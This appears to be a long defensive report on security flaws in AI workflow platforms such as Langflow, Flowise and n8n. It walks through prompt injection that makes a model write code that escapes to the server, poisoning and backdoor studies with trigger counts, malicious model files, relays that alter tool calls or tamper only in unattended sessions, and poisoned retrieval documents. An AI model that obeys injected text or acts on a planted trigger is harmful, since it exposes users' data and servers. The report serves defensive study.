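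The intelligence company VulnCheck runs real but deliberately vulnerable copies of Langflow as decoys to see what attackers do. On 30 August 2026, the decoys recorded more than 50 attacks through CVE-2026-0768 within a few hours. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Critical Langflow and Rails Flaws in Credential-Probing and C2 Activity* (2026) reported that the count had reached 360 by 31 August. Most of the traffic came from Russia, and all of it hit decoys in the UK. The attackers looked for keys to OpenAI and Amazon's cloud, Langflow's administrator login, and the secret key that signs Langflow's login tokens. An attacker who copies that signing key may still be able to forge logins after the owner upgrades Langflow, unless the owner also replaces the key.

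Reports differ on which Langflow flaw attackers were using in August 2026. On 6 August, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* (2026) warned of attacks through CVE-2026-9198. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) counted 275 IP addresses trying to exploit another flaw, which exposes the signing key, between 19 and 31 August. VulnCheck's alert concerned CVE-2026-0768, and the company's vice-president, Caitlin Condon, called it the first exploitation of that flaw (quoted in Paganini, *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks*, 2026). These reports could all be correct, since different attackers can use different flaws in the same weeks. However, three of Langflow's CVE numbers concern the same code check, so the number given to an attack may depend partly on the detection rule that caught it.

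*Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity) gives VulnCheck's count of Langflow flaws with evidence of exploitation. The count was one before 2026 and 12 by mid-August 2026, and CVE-2026-0768 then raised it to 13. The table compares some of VulnCheck's dates with the dates on which CISA added the same flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

| Flaw | VulnCheck recorded exploitation | CISA listed it |
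|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | 12 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 |
| CVE-2026-0770 | 14 February 2026 | 21 July 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 19 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0769 | 24 June 2026 | Not by 30 October 2026 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | 4 August 2026 | 4 August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0768 | 30 August 2026 | Not by 30 October 2026 |

A company that waits for CISA's list before patching would have been five months late for CVE-2026-0770.

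VulnCheck also counted more than 15,000 successful attacks on its decoys through three flaws, CVE-2026-0769, CVE-2025-3248 and CVE-2026-5027. Automated attacks can hit the same decoy many times, and VulnCheck could see only hundreds of vulnerable Langflow servers on the internet, so the count doesn't show how many companies lost data. It does show that the attacks work and that attackers make them routinely, which nobody has yet shown for the data leaks from Copilot Studio and Agentforce.

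Two of the intrusions illustrate what attackers do after gaining access. VulnCheck set up one decoy on 12 May 2026, and an intruder was active on it by 20 May. Over the following days, the intruder installed remote-access software and then ran a program that collected credentials and sent them out in about 20 seconds. On another decoy, an intruder mined cryptocurrency, switched off the server's audit log and began scanning for further targets. Neither intruder needed to lock files or stop a workflow, so the owner of a real server might not have noticed.

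### What Langflow 1.13.0 fixed

IBM, which owns Langflow, disclosed four more flaws on 28 October 2026. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reported them on 2 November. Two have a severity score of 9.8 and require no account. CVE-2026-93680 lets an attacker bypass the login, and CVE-2026-110186 lets an attacker run code. Of the two that require an account, one exposes credentials to attackers, and the other lets them make Langflow's built-in AI assistant produce a component that runs commands on the server.

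The only fix is version 1.13.0, which Langflow released on 22 October. Every release from 1.0.0 through 1.12.8 has the flaws, and 1.12.8 came out on the same day as the fix. In September, Holm Security had advised moving to version 1.12.0 or later, so companies that followed this advice had to upgrade again about seven weeks later. As of 30 October, neither of the two critical flaws was in CISA's catalogue.

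Version 1.13.0 also turned off automatic login by default. Until then, Langflow logged every visitor in as an administrator without a password, unless the owner disabled this. According to a description in the code, the setting was only for development. But Langflow was also designed for sharing workflows over the internet, as Reiter and colleagues point out, so a team could easily put an experiment online with the setting still on. Requiring a login for a dangerous feature does little to protect a server that logs everyone in automatically. IBM did not say whether servers with automatic login turned off were safe from the new flaws.

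### A prompt that becomes a program in Flowise

Flowise has a node called the CSV Agent, which works with data in a table. The model writes a short Python program, and Flowise runs it. OSV's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026) describes how this could go wrong:

1. An attacker sends a prompt injection to a Flowise chatbot that uses the node.
2. The model follows it and answers with a malicious program.
3. Flowise checks the program against a list of forbidden instructions, but the program gets past the list.
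4. The program runs on the server without a sandbox.

Zero Day Initiative's *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) confirms that the attacker needs no login and that the code runs with the rights of the Flowise service. It attributes the flaw to Flowise putting untrusted data into the model's prompt without cleaning it properly. Unlike the earlier attacks on agents, which could misuse only the tools the builder had attached, this one lets the attacker act outside the workflow, so a builder who carefully limited the agent's tools would still be exposed.

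OSV gives the flaw a score of 9.5 and rates the attack as complex. BugsToday's *Flowise Turns Prompt Injection Into RCE. The CSV Agent Is the Weapon* (2026) reports a Zero Day Initiative score of 9.8 with low complexity. OSV's complexity rating fits the steps better, because the attacker has to find wording that a particular model will follow and code that the filter will miss. But the attacker can keep trying, and neither OSV nor the Zero Day Initiative mentions any limit on attempts or reports real attacks.

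This was the second report about the same code. Trend Micro's researchers had reported the earlier flaw, CVE-2026-41264, on 26 February 2026, and Flowise published it on 15 April with a fix in version 3.1.0, according to Securityv0's *CVE-2026-41264 turns Flowise's CSV Agent into a remote Python interpreter* (2026). Eight days later, one of the researchers, Dre Cura, reported that the node was still vulnerable. The second fix came in version 3.1.3.

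n8n's N8scape flaw was similar in one respect. Both products ran Python through Pyodide, a version of the language built to run inside a JavaScript program, and in both cases code escaped into the server. The n8n attacker had to write the code and needed an account to submit it. On Flowise, the model wrote it for anyone who could send a message.

### Add-ons that receive the credentials

An attacker can also put malicious code in a component that a builder installs, which is called a supply-chain attack. n8n users can add community nodes, which outside developers publish on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. In January 2026, Raj and Plate of the security company Endor Labs described malicious packages that posed as n8n integrations. The Hacker News listed eight such packages and called them the first supply-chain attack aimed explicitly at n8n.

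Raj and Plate analyzed a malicious add-on that posed as a connector for Google Ads. After installation, it appeared in the editor alongside n8n's own nodes. It showed an ordinary form for connecting an advertising account, and n8n encrypted and stored what the builder entered. When the workflow ran, the node requested the credential, as every node must, and n8n decrypted and returned it. The node then sent it to the attacker's server. The stolen data included a refresh token, which lets the holder obtain new access tokens long afterwards.

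n8n's encryption did not fail here. Google accepts a request only with a valid token, so the node that makes the request has to have the token in readable form. Encryption protects a stolen copy of the database but can't protect a credential from the program that uses it. An agent's model can work without seeing the token, but a community node runs as part of the platform.

This package took the credential that users entered in its own form. Another malicious package could probably take other credentials too, because n8n does not isolate community nodes. They run with the same access as n8n itself and can read the server's files and settings. A node that formats dates could therefore be as dangerous as one that asks for a password, and the builder would have less reason to suspect it.

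The packages had visible warning signs. All their names began with "n8n-nodes", but several continued with random letters. The fake Google Ads package had no clear description, and its makers had left in files that let the researchers reconstruct the original code. Anyone who read the package's npm page would have had good reason to avoid it, but a builder in the support department may not know that the page exists.

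Nobody knows how many builders were deceived by them, and neither report names a victim. The eight packages were downloaded about 28,000 times in total, but not every download leads to an installation, and automated mirrors and security scanners probably account for many. One package had 8,385 downloads in total, but Raj and Plate recorded only 80 in a week.

Automated scanning would not have reliably identified the malicious packages. The Hacker News found four more packages from the same accounts. A commercial scanner cleared one that Endor Labs later confirmed was malicious, and flagged another that Endor Labs judged harmless. n8n warns that community nodes can carry out malicious actions on the server and advises companies that host n8n themselves to disable these nodes.

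### Shared templates

A shared template is a workflow that someone else designed, which the builder imports and connects to their own accounts. It usually contains no credentials and often no new software, but Raj and Plate point out that the builder takes on the designer's security assumptions. A template that was safe for a designer who received enquiries only from colleagues can become hijackable when a company attaches it to a public form.

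The expressions in an imported template run on the importer's server, just as the importer's own do. Exploiting CVE-2025-68613 required an account that could submit an expression, but an attacker without one might have persuaded a legitimate user to import a template containing the malicious expression. A template can also require a community node, which gives the builder a reason to install a package they would not otherwise have looked for.

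Some administrators try to reduce this risk by forbidding custom code. Langflow has a setting that disables custom components, but in August 2026 IBM disclosed a flaw in how Langflow evaluated flow templates, CVE-2026-19295, that let logged-in users bypass the setting. Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026) reports that these users could then run operating-system commands. The flaw concerned misuse by account holders rather than malicious templates from strangers.

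A builder can read a template before running it. The editor shows the template's nodes and links, and opening a node shows its expressions. Few builders could recognise a malicious expression, but many could notice that a template for summarising invoices also sends data to an unfamiliar web address. Builders can't inspect a community node this way, because the editor shows only its settings.

### Running the platform or renting it

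Hosting with the supplier mainly changes who has to install the fix. n8n released the version that repaired Ni8mare on 18 November 2025, 50 days before it disclosed the flaw. This protected companies that update routinely, but left those that wait for a security notice exposed when attackers could first read about the flaw. The scans in January found tens of thousands of servers still on old versions. n8n told its cloud customers it would upgrade them within 12 hours. Some of them were apparently still on vulnerable versions too, but they didn't have to do anything.

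Platforms hosted by the supplier can have the same flaws as self-hosted ones. SC Media reported that CVE-2026-21877 affected both n8n's cloud and self-hosted servers. Supplier hosting also creates a risk that a company's own server doesn't have, because one mistake by the supplier can expose many customers, as ServiceNow's BodySnatcher flaw did.

| | On the company's own server | On the supplier's servers |
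|---|---|---|
| Who installs fixes | The company, if someone there knows the server exists | The supplier |
| What one break-in can expose | The connections of one company | Potentially those of many customers |
| What the company can inspect | The whole server and its logs, unless an intruder has altered them | Whatever the supplier chooses to show |
| Who can restrict access to the server | The company, for example by allowing only its own network | Mostly the supplier |

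For a single company, the number of other victims matters less than its own chance of being one. A thief with the support team's tokens can read the same customer records whether the tokens came from n8n's cloud or the company's own server. The number of tokens a supplier holds matters indirectly, because a larger store makes the supplier a more attractive target. It matters more to regulators and to anyone whose records are held by several of the supplier's customers.

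A company with nobody responsible for updates is probably safer letting the supplier host the platform. Attackers scan the internet for outdated servers, and VulnCheck's decoy lasted eight days. Self-hosting makes more sense for a company that can install fixes within days and keep the editor off the public internet. Even then, the forms and web addresses that start workflows often have to stay public, and attackers could exploit the Ni8mare flaw through a form.

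Updating an exposed server also leaves stolen keys valid. Cyera's *What Ni8mare Teaches Security Leaders About ShadowAI and Modern Risk* (2026) advises owners of a publicly accessible n8n server to assume that an intruder has been there, to rebuild it if they can, and to replace every credential it held. For the support mailbox, the employee has to revoke the old connections and sign in to the mailbox and the database again. On a server shared by a whole company, every builder has to do the same, including those who have left or forgotten that they built anything. Cyera sells data-security products and so has an interest in making the task sound large, but there does not seem to be a shortcut.

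## Compromised and substituted models

A company that patches its platform and avoids community nodes can still connect its support mailbox to a model that isn't what the builder thinks it is. Most builders choose a model by name. An attacker can interfere with the data used to train that model, the files that contain it, the address from which software fetches or calls it, or the other companies that sometimes relay requests to it.

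| Problem | What the attacker needs | What the builder sees | What the workflow does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | A way to get text into the data that trains or adapts the model | The right model, answering normally | Works normally until a cue appears |
| Malicious code in the model's files | A convincing fake, or control of a real publisher's account | A download that may look genuine | May run normally while the code steals credentials |
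| A name that leads to a different model | An abandoned name that anyone can register | The same name as before | Runs whatever the attacker uploaded |
| A dishonest or breached relay | Control of the service that passes requests to the model, or of its software | Plausible answers under the right model name | May use a cheaper model, carry out altered tool calls or expose data |

### How few documents a backdoor needs

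Developers collect much of their training data from the public web, where strangers can plant text. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

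Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). To plant a backdoor that made the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase, they added 100, 250 or 500 documents containing examples of this to the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

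The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They got the same result with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

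All this evidence comes from laboratories. The team didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. The team also didn't study backdoors that make an agent take harmful actions, which it left to future work.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that fine-tuned agent models on public sites can contain such triggers. If one of these models handled the support mailbox, the attacker could activate the backdoor by emailing the trigger. Unlike prompt injection, this wouldn't require finding wording that gets the model to follow the attacker's instructions.

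### When clean data strengthens the poison

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own support emails might add examples from elsewhere after testing them separately. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, show how such a test could miss poisoned examples. They instructed Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for just as long on the 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect.

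The proposed explanation is that the name and the task always appear together in the poisoned lists, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. Training favours the task, which ordinary conversations don't contain, so no German appears there. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. In the researchers' simplified statistical model, the share of the trait that appears with the trigger is

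L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely their tasks match, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent resistance to linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and identical tasks (q = 1), L is about 3% with 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 clean examples are added. The formula doesn't cover every case, since another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data.

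The effect on harmful behaviour was smaller. The researchers fine-tuned on examples in which a model games its grading criteria under a standing instruction to do so. Training on these examples alone raised the rate of misaligned answers under that instruction from 4.3% to 6.7%. When the poisoned examples made up only 20% of the training set, the rate was 15.7%. It stayed near the original level under a normal instruction.

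This seems to conflict with the finding that clean data hardly matters. But in their fine-tuning tests, Souly and colleagues paired every poisoned example with a refusal of a harmful question that lacked the trigger. Those pairs may already have supplied the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add.

Clarke and colleagues' language-model results come from two small models and poisoned data created for the experiments. The results are still a reason for a company to test both each batch of training data and the model it has trained on the full mixture.

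### Model files that steal credentials

A downloaded model often comes with ordinary programs, such as a script that loads it, and attackers have used these programs to distribute malware. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI model that the security company found on 7 May 2026 on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The page copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but also told users to run an included file. On Windows, the file installed a program that stole saved passwords, login sessions and access tokens.

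The fake repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes these numbers were almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names in two patterns that looked automatically generated. The download count is therefore a poor measure of the number of victims. Hugging Face removed the page. HiddenLayer also found six other repositories with a nearly identical loader under another account.

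The harm to a builder could extend well beyond the model, because an attacker can use a stolen login session to get into accounts even if they require a second login factor. Testing the model's answers would not reveal the theft, because the malicious code was in the loading script.

### A familiar name, a different model

Software usually fetches a Hugging Face model by author name and model name. When an author deletes their account, someone else can register the author name and upload a different model under the same model name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found models with abandoned author names in the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. In a test on each platform, they registered one of these names, uploaded a model with hidden code and deployed it from the catalogue, which gave them access to the environment running the model.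 On Google's platform this was a container with limited access, while on Azure they obtained the permissions of the service that hosted the model.

If the author deletes the account, the model disappears and new downloads fail until somebody recreates it. These failures may alert the builder. But an author who sells or reorganises a business may transfer the model to a new account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, and workflows continue to run. If an attacker later registers the old name, the redirect stops working and requests go to the attacker's model without interruption.

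The researchers found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects but reported no criminal use. Since they notified Google in February 2025, the company has scanned its catalogue daily and blocked models whose authors' accounts no longer exist. The researchers describe no similar change at Microsoft and say that the risk remains. A company can avoid most of this risk by specifying an exact version of the model or keeping its own checked copy.

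### Relays that read and change requests

A relay, also called a router or gateway, offers many models through one address. Companies use relays to manage keys, control costs and switch to another model when one fails, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). Some run their own, while others buy access from resellers, often at a discount.

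An ordinary relay has to read each request to pass it on, so it handles customers' emails, database records and the model's tool calls in plain text. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that if someone alters a tool call on the way back, the agent carries out the altered version. In the support mailbox, a dishonest relay could change the recipient of a reply even if the model answered correctly and the email contained no prompt injection. The usual setup doesn't check that the tool call the platform receives matches the one the model wrote.

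In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid relays bought through Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify shops and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid and eight free relays inserted malicious code. Seventeen accessed cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one used a planted key to take cryptocurrency. The nine that inserted code were about 2% of the sample, but this isn't an estimate for gateways that companies run themselves or buy from established suppliers.

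Some of the tampering was selective. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes one case that began only after 50 requests, and another that affected only sessions where commands ran without human approval. An automated workflow without an approval step meets both conditions after a day or two of normal use.

Resellers may also deliver a worse model than the one they advertise. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the same knowledge questions to 20 relays and to the official versions of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Seven of the ten cheap relays, and two of the ten that charged the official price or more, served at least one model that behaved differently from the official version. The sample wasn't random, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Changed settings or instructions can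 also lower accuracy, so a poor score doesn't prove that the relay swapped the model. Still, the model one relay sold as Opus answered 41% of the questions correctly, against 100% for the official model.

Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers to ordinary requests about code and software setup. This is consistent with the earlier study, because single, harmless requests wouldn't trigger tampering that activates only in a long or unattended session. But four relays returned tool calls that the request had forbidden, and five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text that customers pay for) than the official service did for identical requests.

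Attackers can also compromise a relay whose operator is honest. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions of the gateway software LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the versions were available for about 40 minutes and contained a program that collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets. The company's cloud service and official container image were unaffected. People who had never chosen LiteLLM could still have installed an altered version, because other AI tools may fetch LiteLLM automatically without specifying a version.

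Help Net Security attributes the breach to "dependency confusion", which tricks software into fetching the wrong package. LiteLLM suspects that attackers published the packages directly, using credentials stolen through a security scanner in its release process. LiteLLM's account is probably more reliable, although the company was still investigating when it published it.

### Poisoned documents and memory

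An attacker can also change a workflow's answers by changing what the model reads. Many agents search company documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Some also have a memory, which stores notes from earlier runs and adds them to later prompts.

Suppose the support agent consults a returns policy on a shared drive. If someone changes the deadline from 30 days to 90, or replaces the phone number for complaints, the agent will pass the false information on to customers. A better model wouldn't help, because it would also repeat what the policy says. A colleague who forgets to update the document can cause the same problem.

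According to *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), an attacker who has altered a document can wait for an ordinary user's question to make the agent retrieve it, without ever contacting the agent. The study tested 18 models in artificial applications, so it isn't evidence of attacks on real companies. Its documents contained prompt injections, but an attacker could instead insert false information, such as a wrong deadline. This contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for commands would have nothing to detect.

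Pluto Security found a similar weakness in Copilot Studio when it tested text from web services, connected agents and tool descriptions. The platform reliably caught obvious commands, but when the text read like normal product information, the agent included links from the text in its answers without a warning.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) argues that "poisoning" is too broad a term, because the remedy depends on what the attacker has changed. A company can restore a document from an earlier version once it notices the change, but it can't simply delete a backdoor from a model. An agent's memory is easy to clear but can carry a problem from one customer to another. If a support agent saves a false note from customer A's email in shared memory, the note could affect its reply to customer B.

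### When the supplier changes the model

A tested workflow can also start behaving differently when the supplier replaces the default model, even though the builder's prompt, nodes and connections haven't changed. The new model may be better overall and still break the workflow. If the old model labelled an email "billing" and the new one writes "billing question", an If node that looks for the exact word will send the email down the wrong branch. The new model might also refuse a task that the old one completed, or follow instructions in a hostile email that the old one ignored.

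Setting the model in one place may not control every model an agent uses. In Pluto Security's Copilot Studio tests, three default models could handle a single message: Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the agent itself, GPT-4.1 mini for its Prompt tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for its Computer Use tool, which operates a web browser. Builders choose each model separately, and Microsoft's page on choosing an agent's model didn't list the defaults for the tools.

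A refusal by one model also doesn't necessarily stop the others. The Prompt tool refused all five of Pluto Security's hostile requests, but the main agent didn't treat the refusals as a warning and continued with other tools. A builder who replaced the Prompt tool's model could therefore lose a protection without knowing it existed. Conversation transcripts can show which model a tool used, so an administrator can check for a change afterwards.

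### What testing can detect

The most useful test for a builder is to run the workflow at regular intervals on a fixed set of realistic emails with known correct outcomes. If a model change affects 5% of emails, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected email. The test should check the actions the workflow takes as well as the wording of its replies.

Partial substitution is harder to detect. Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that sometimes replaced GPT-6 Astra with its cheaper relative GPT-6 Luna. Their test flagged every simulation in which Luna gave all the answers, 77.7% of those in which it gave half, and only 4.0% of those in which it gave a quarter. Detection rates in practice are probably lower, because the researchers chose the questions using answers from the same models.

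Results also go out of date. When the team repeated its tests 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 combinations of relay and model had gained or lost a flag. One relay that had matched the official Astra in the first round scored about 25 percentage points below it in the second. Small changes in score are less meaningful because the official Astra's own score varied between 95.2% and 99.2% across the first-round collections.

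A relay that tampers only with unattended sessions can pass every test that a person supervises, just as a backdoored model can pass tests that don't include its trigger. Malicious code that runs when a model is loaded may not affect the model's answers at all, so someone has to inspect the files before loading them.

### Hosted models and downloaded weights

Builders who pick a hosted model from a menu face different risks from those who download a model's weights (its trained parameters). The studies don't measure how often these problems affect builders in practice, so the ratings below are judgements.

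| Problem | Hosted model from a menu | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Probably unlikely, but the builder can't check | More likely if a stranger fine-tuned the model |
| Malicious files | Very unlikely with the supplier's own models | A real threat, with confirmed attacks |
| Reused name | Possible if the menu includes models from public sites | Possible whenever software fetches a model by name |
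| Dishonest or breached relay | Unlikely unless someone has set up a relay | No reseller if the model runs locally, but gateway software may still be present |
| Poisoned documents or memory | Possible wherever an agent uses them | Equally possible |
| Unannounced model change | Likely over a long enough period | Unlikely if the company keeps a fixed copy |

A changed model or an altered document is more likely than a backdoor to cause problems for an employee who builds the support mailbox from a menu. Downloading the model's weights protects against a supplier's changes, but the company then has to check the files itself. A discounted relay is hard to justify for a mailbox that handles customer records, because the relay's operator can read every record the agent retrieves, even if the relay delivers the model it advertises.

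## What non-specialist builders miss

When an employee picks a model for the support mailbox, the menu doesn't show that the choice affects security. Platforms also present several other security decisions as ordinary settings for getting the workflow running.

| Decision | What the builder sees | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Who may start the workflow | A choice of trigger, or a login requirement that gets in the way during testing | Who can send the agent text or use its tools |
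| Whose account it uses | A button for connecting a service | Whose permissions everyone borrows |
| Who can open the result | A folder, a channel or a sharing link | Who can read the customers' data |
| What the platform logs | Often nothing, because a default applies | Whether anyone can later find out what happened |

Microsoft gives the example of a support employee who connects a help-desk agent to a company database, then turns off the login requirement because only colleagues will use the agent. Without a login, anyone who has the link can use it. Copilot Studio recommends a login by default and warns builders who go without one, first while they design the agent and again when they publish it. But a builder who thinks of the agent as internal can easily dismiss both warnings. According to Microsoft, this simple agent has more than half of the ten common mistakes on its list, and security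 teams rarely get an alert when someone creates one like it.

Other decisions may come with no warning. OWASP describes a form that stores colleagues' personal details in the builder's own email account, which the people filling it in have no way of knowing. Without logging, nobody can reconstruct a break-in, but if the builder turns on detailed logging to find a fault and forgets to turn it off, the log fills up with customers' data.

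### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP's list covers software that citizen developers make with low-code platforms, AI coding assistants and agents.

| Risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| 1. Blind trust | The builder accepts templates, components or generated code without checking them |
| 2. Account impersonation | Everyone who uses the software acts under the builder's account or a shared one |
| 3. Authorization misuse | Connections permit more than the task needs and outlast it |
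| 4. Sensitive data leakage and handling failures | Data ends up somewhere less protected, or one change breaks several linked workflows |
| 5. Authentication and secure communication failures | Builders use weak logins, readable passwords or unencrypted connections |
| 6. Vulnerable and untrusted components | One flawed part spreads to everything that reuses it |
| 7. Security misconfiguration | A setting leaves data open to people who should not see it |
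| 8. Injection handling failures | The software treats an outsider's text as a command |
| 9. Asset management failures | Forgotten software keeps running without an owner or updates |
| 10. Security logging and monitoring failures | Logs contain too little to investigate an incident, or sensitive data that should not be there |

The ranking rests on expert judgement. OWASP publishes incidence rates for its better-known list of web application risks, but not for this one. This list has two named contributors and five named reviewers, and most of its examples are invented. The entries also overlap. Ruth's shared lookup agent, for instance, fits both the second and the third. The list is useful for checking a review for gaps, but its order isn't evidence that the fourth risk is more common than the ninth.

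### Blind trust

By blind trust, OWASP means accepting what a platform or model produces without independently checking that it is accurate and secure. It ranks this first because it makes all the other risks worse, and it advises security teams to assume that citizen developers work this way. It names three biases:

- **Automation bias:** builders assume that generated code and ready-made components are secure because the platform offers them.
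- **Availability heuristic:** builders choose whatever is easiest to get over what is best.
- **Anchoring bias:** builders stay with the first template or design they see, including its insecure settings.

Psychologists use "availability heuristic" differently, to mean judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. The only research in OWASP's reading list for this entry is about people who took more risks because they trusted a sham enhancement technology. The biases are a plausible explanation for why builders accept bad defaults, but OWASP provides no measurements of them among builders.

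One of its scenarios shows why asking for security may not be enough. A builder asks an AI assistant to set up an account that can only read files. The assistant uses a setting it made up, so the restriction has no effect and the account gets full control. The setup runs without an error, and the builder trusts it more because they asked for the restriction.

Survey evidence suggests that many non-specialist builders know the code they generate has weaknesses. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who practise vibe coding, or creating software by describing it to an AI model and judging the result mostly by running it. The sample had equal numbers of non-developers, novices and professionals. All three groups had similar opinions of the code's quality and recognised its weaknesses, but they differed in how they checked it. About 45% of professionals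 said they always check the code before using it, and the only people who reported never checking were non-developers. Less experienced people also found it harder to understand the code when something went wrong, and more often just asked the AI to try again.

These habits are self-reported, and nobody tested whether the professionals' checks caught security flaws. The pattern does fit *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), the team's earlier review of 101 blogs, forums and other practitioner sources, which found that people often skipped tests or left the checking to the AI. If non-developers already know that generated code can be flawed, a course that only tells them so will change little.

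### Nine scripts for office tasks

In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) examined small scripts of the kind an office worker might request. They chose three tasks: collecting product prices from a website, emailing a list of people from a template, and sorting new files into folders. They gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini the same prompt once for each task and kept the nine resulting Python scripts unchanged. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, then reviewed each script and listed up to five vulnerabilities.

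It reported vulnerabilities in every script, 45 in all. Removing duplicates left 17 types, nine of which appeared in code from all three models. Kahn and Hastings scored each type with CVSS 3.1. Fetching any web address the script receives, including addresses inside the company's network, scored 9.3, while leftover code that never runs scored 4.8. The models' total scores differed by less than 10%.

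The email scripts had a flaw: someone who controls an entry in the recipient list could alter or redirect the outgoing messages. If the list comes from a public web form, anyone could do this.

The study is weak evidence of how common such flaws are. The reviewer reached the limit of five findings on all nine scripts, so the total of 45 can't show whether one script was worse than another. The limit probably also made the models look more alike than they are. Nobody confirmed the findings by hand or tried to exploit them. The prompts also named particular Python libraries and asked for "CSS selectors", which few people without programming experience would do.

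### Apps open to the public

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) did much more to confirm their results in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They collected 9,041 open-source applications built almost entirely with Claude Code or Lovable, a service that generates whole apps from a description. They then drew a random sample of 200 from the web applications that were live on the internet. AI auditors produced 11,150 raw reports, and 1,287 remained after duplicates were removed and the flaws were tested to see which ones an attacker could use. Two of the researchers independently reviewed these and kept only those that both considered exploitable.

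That left 1,186 vulnerabilities in 182 applications, or 91% of the sample. The researchers rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities high or critical. In 64% of the applications, people could access data or functions that should have been restricted. One healthcare platform exposed a large amount of customer information.

More than half of the vulnerabilities (55.5%) came from breaking a rule that the user's request hadn't mentioned, such as the rule that the server must check whether a visitor may see a record. The app works just as well without the check, so a builder who tests only whether the app works won't notice that it's missing. Another 6.1% arose because the app relied on the user to take a precaution, such as keeping a backup file out of a public code repository.

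The sample includes only open-source projects, and some of their creators may be programmers. It also has no comparison group of applications written by people, so the 91% doesn't show how much AI added to the problem.

Similar flaws came to light in 2025. Deng and colleagues cite one in Lovable, catalogued as CVE-2025-48757 with a severity score of 9.3. Databases behind Lovable-made sites lacked adequate rules on who could read which records, so strangers could read users' data without logging in. OWASP cites 2025 tests by the security company Veracode, in which over 100 models introduced a known vulnerability in 45% of coding tasks. The 2026 rate from Deng and colleagues is about twice as high, but the two aren't directly comparable because theirs is the share of whole applications with at least one flaw.

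### The Power Apps exposure of 2021

Years earlier, a single default setting had exposed millions of records on Microsoft's Power Apps portals, which staff used, without AI, to build public websites on top of company data. A builder could turn on a data feed that let other programs read a list of records. Anyone on the internet could read this feed unless the builder also turned on a separate setting, table permissions, which was off by default.

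The security company UpGuard came across an open feed in May 2021 and searched for more. It notified 47 organisations, including American Airlines, the state of Indiana and Microsoft, according to its report *By Design* (2021). The portals exposed 38 million records in total, among them vaccination appointments and job applicants' Social Security numbers. One of Microsoft's own portals exposed the payroll contact details of 332,000 people.

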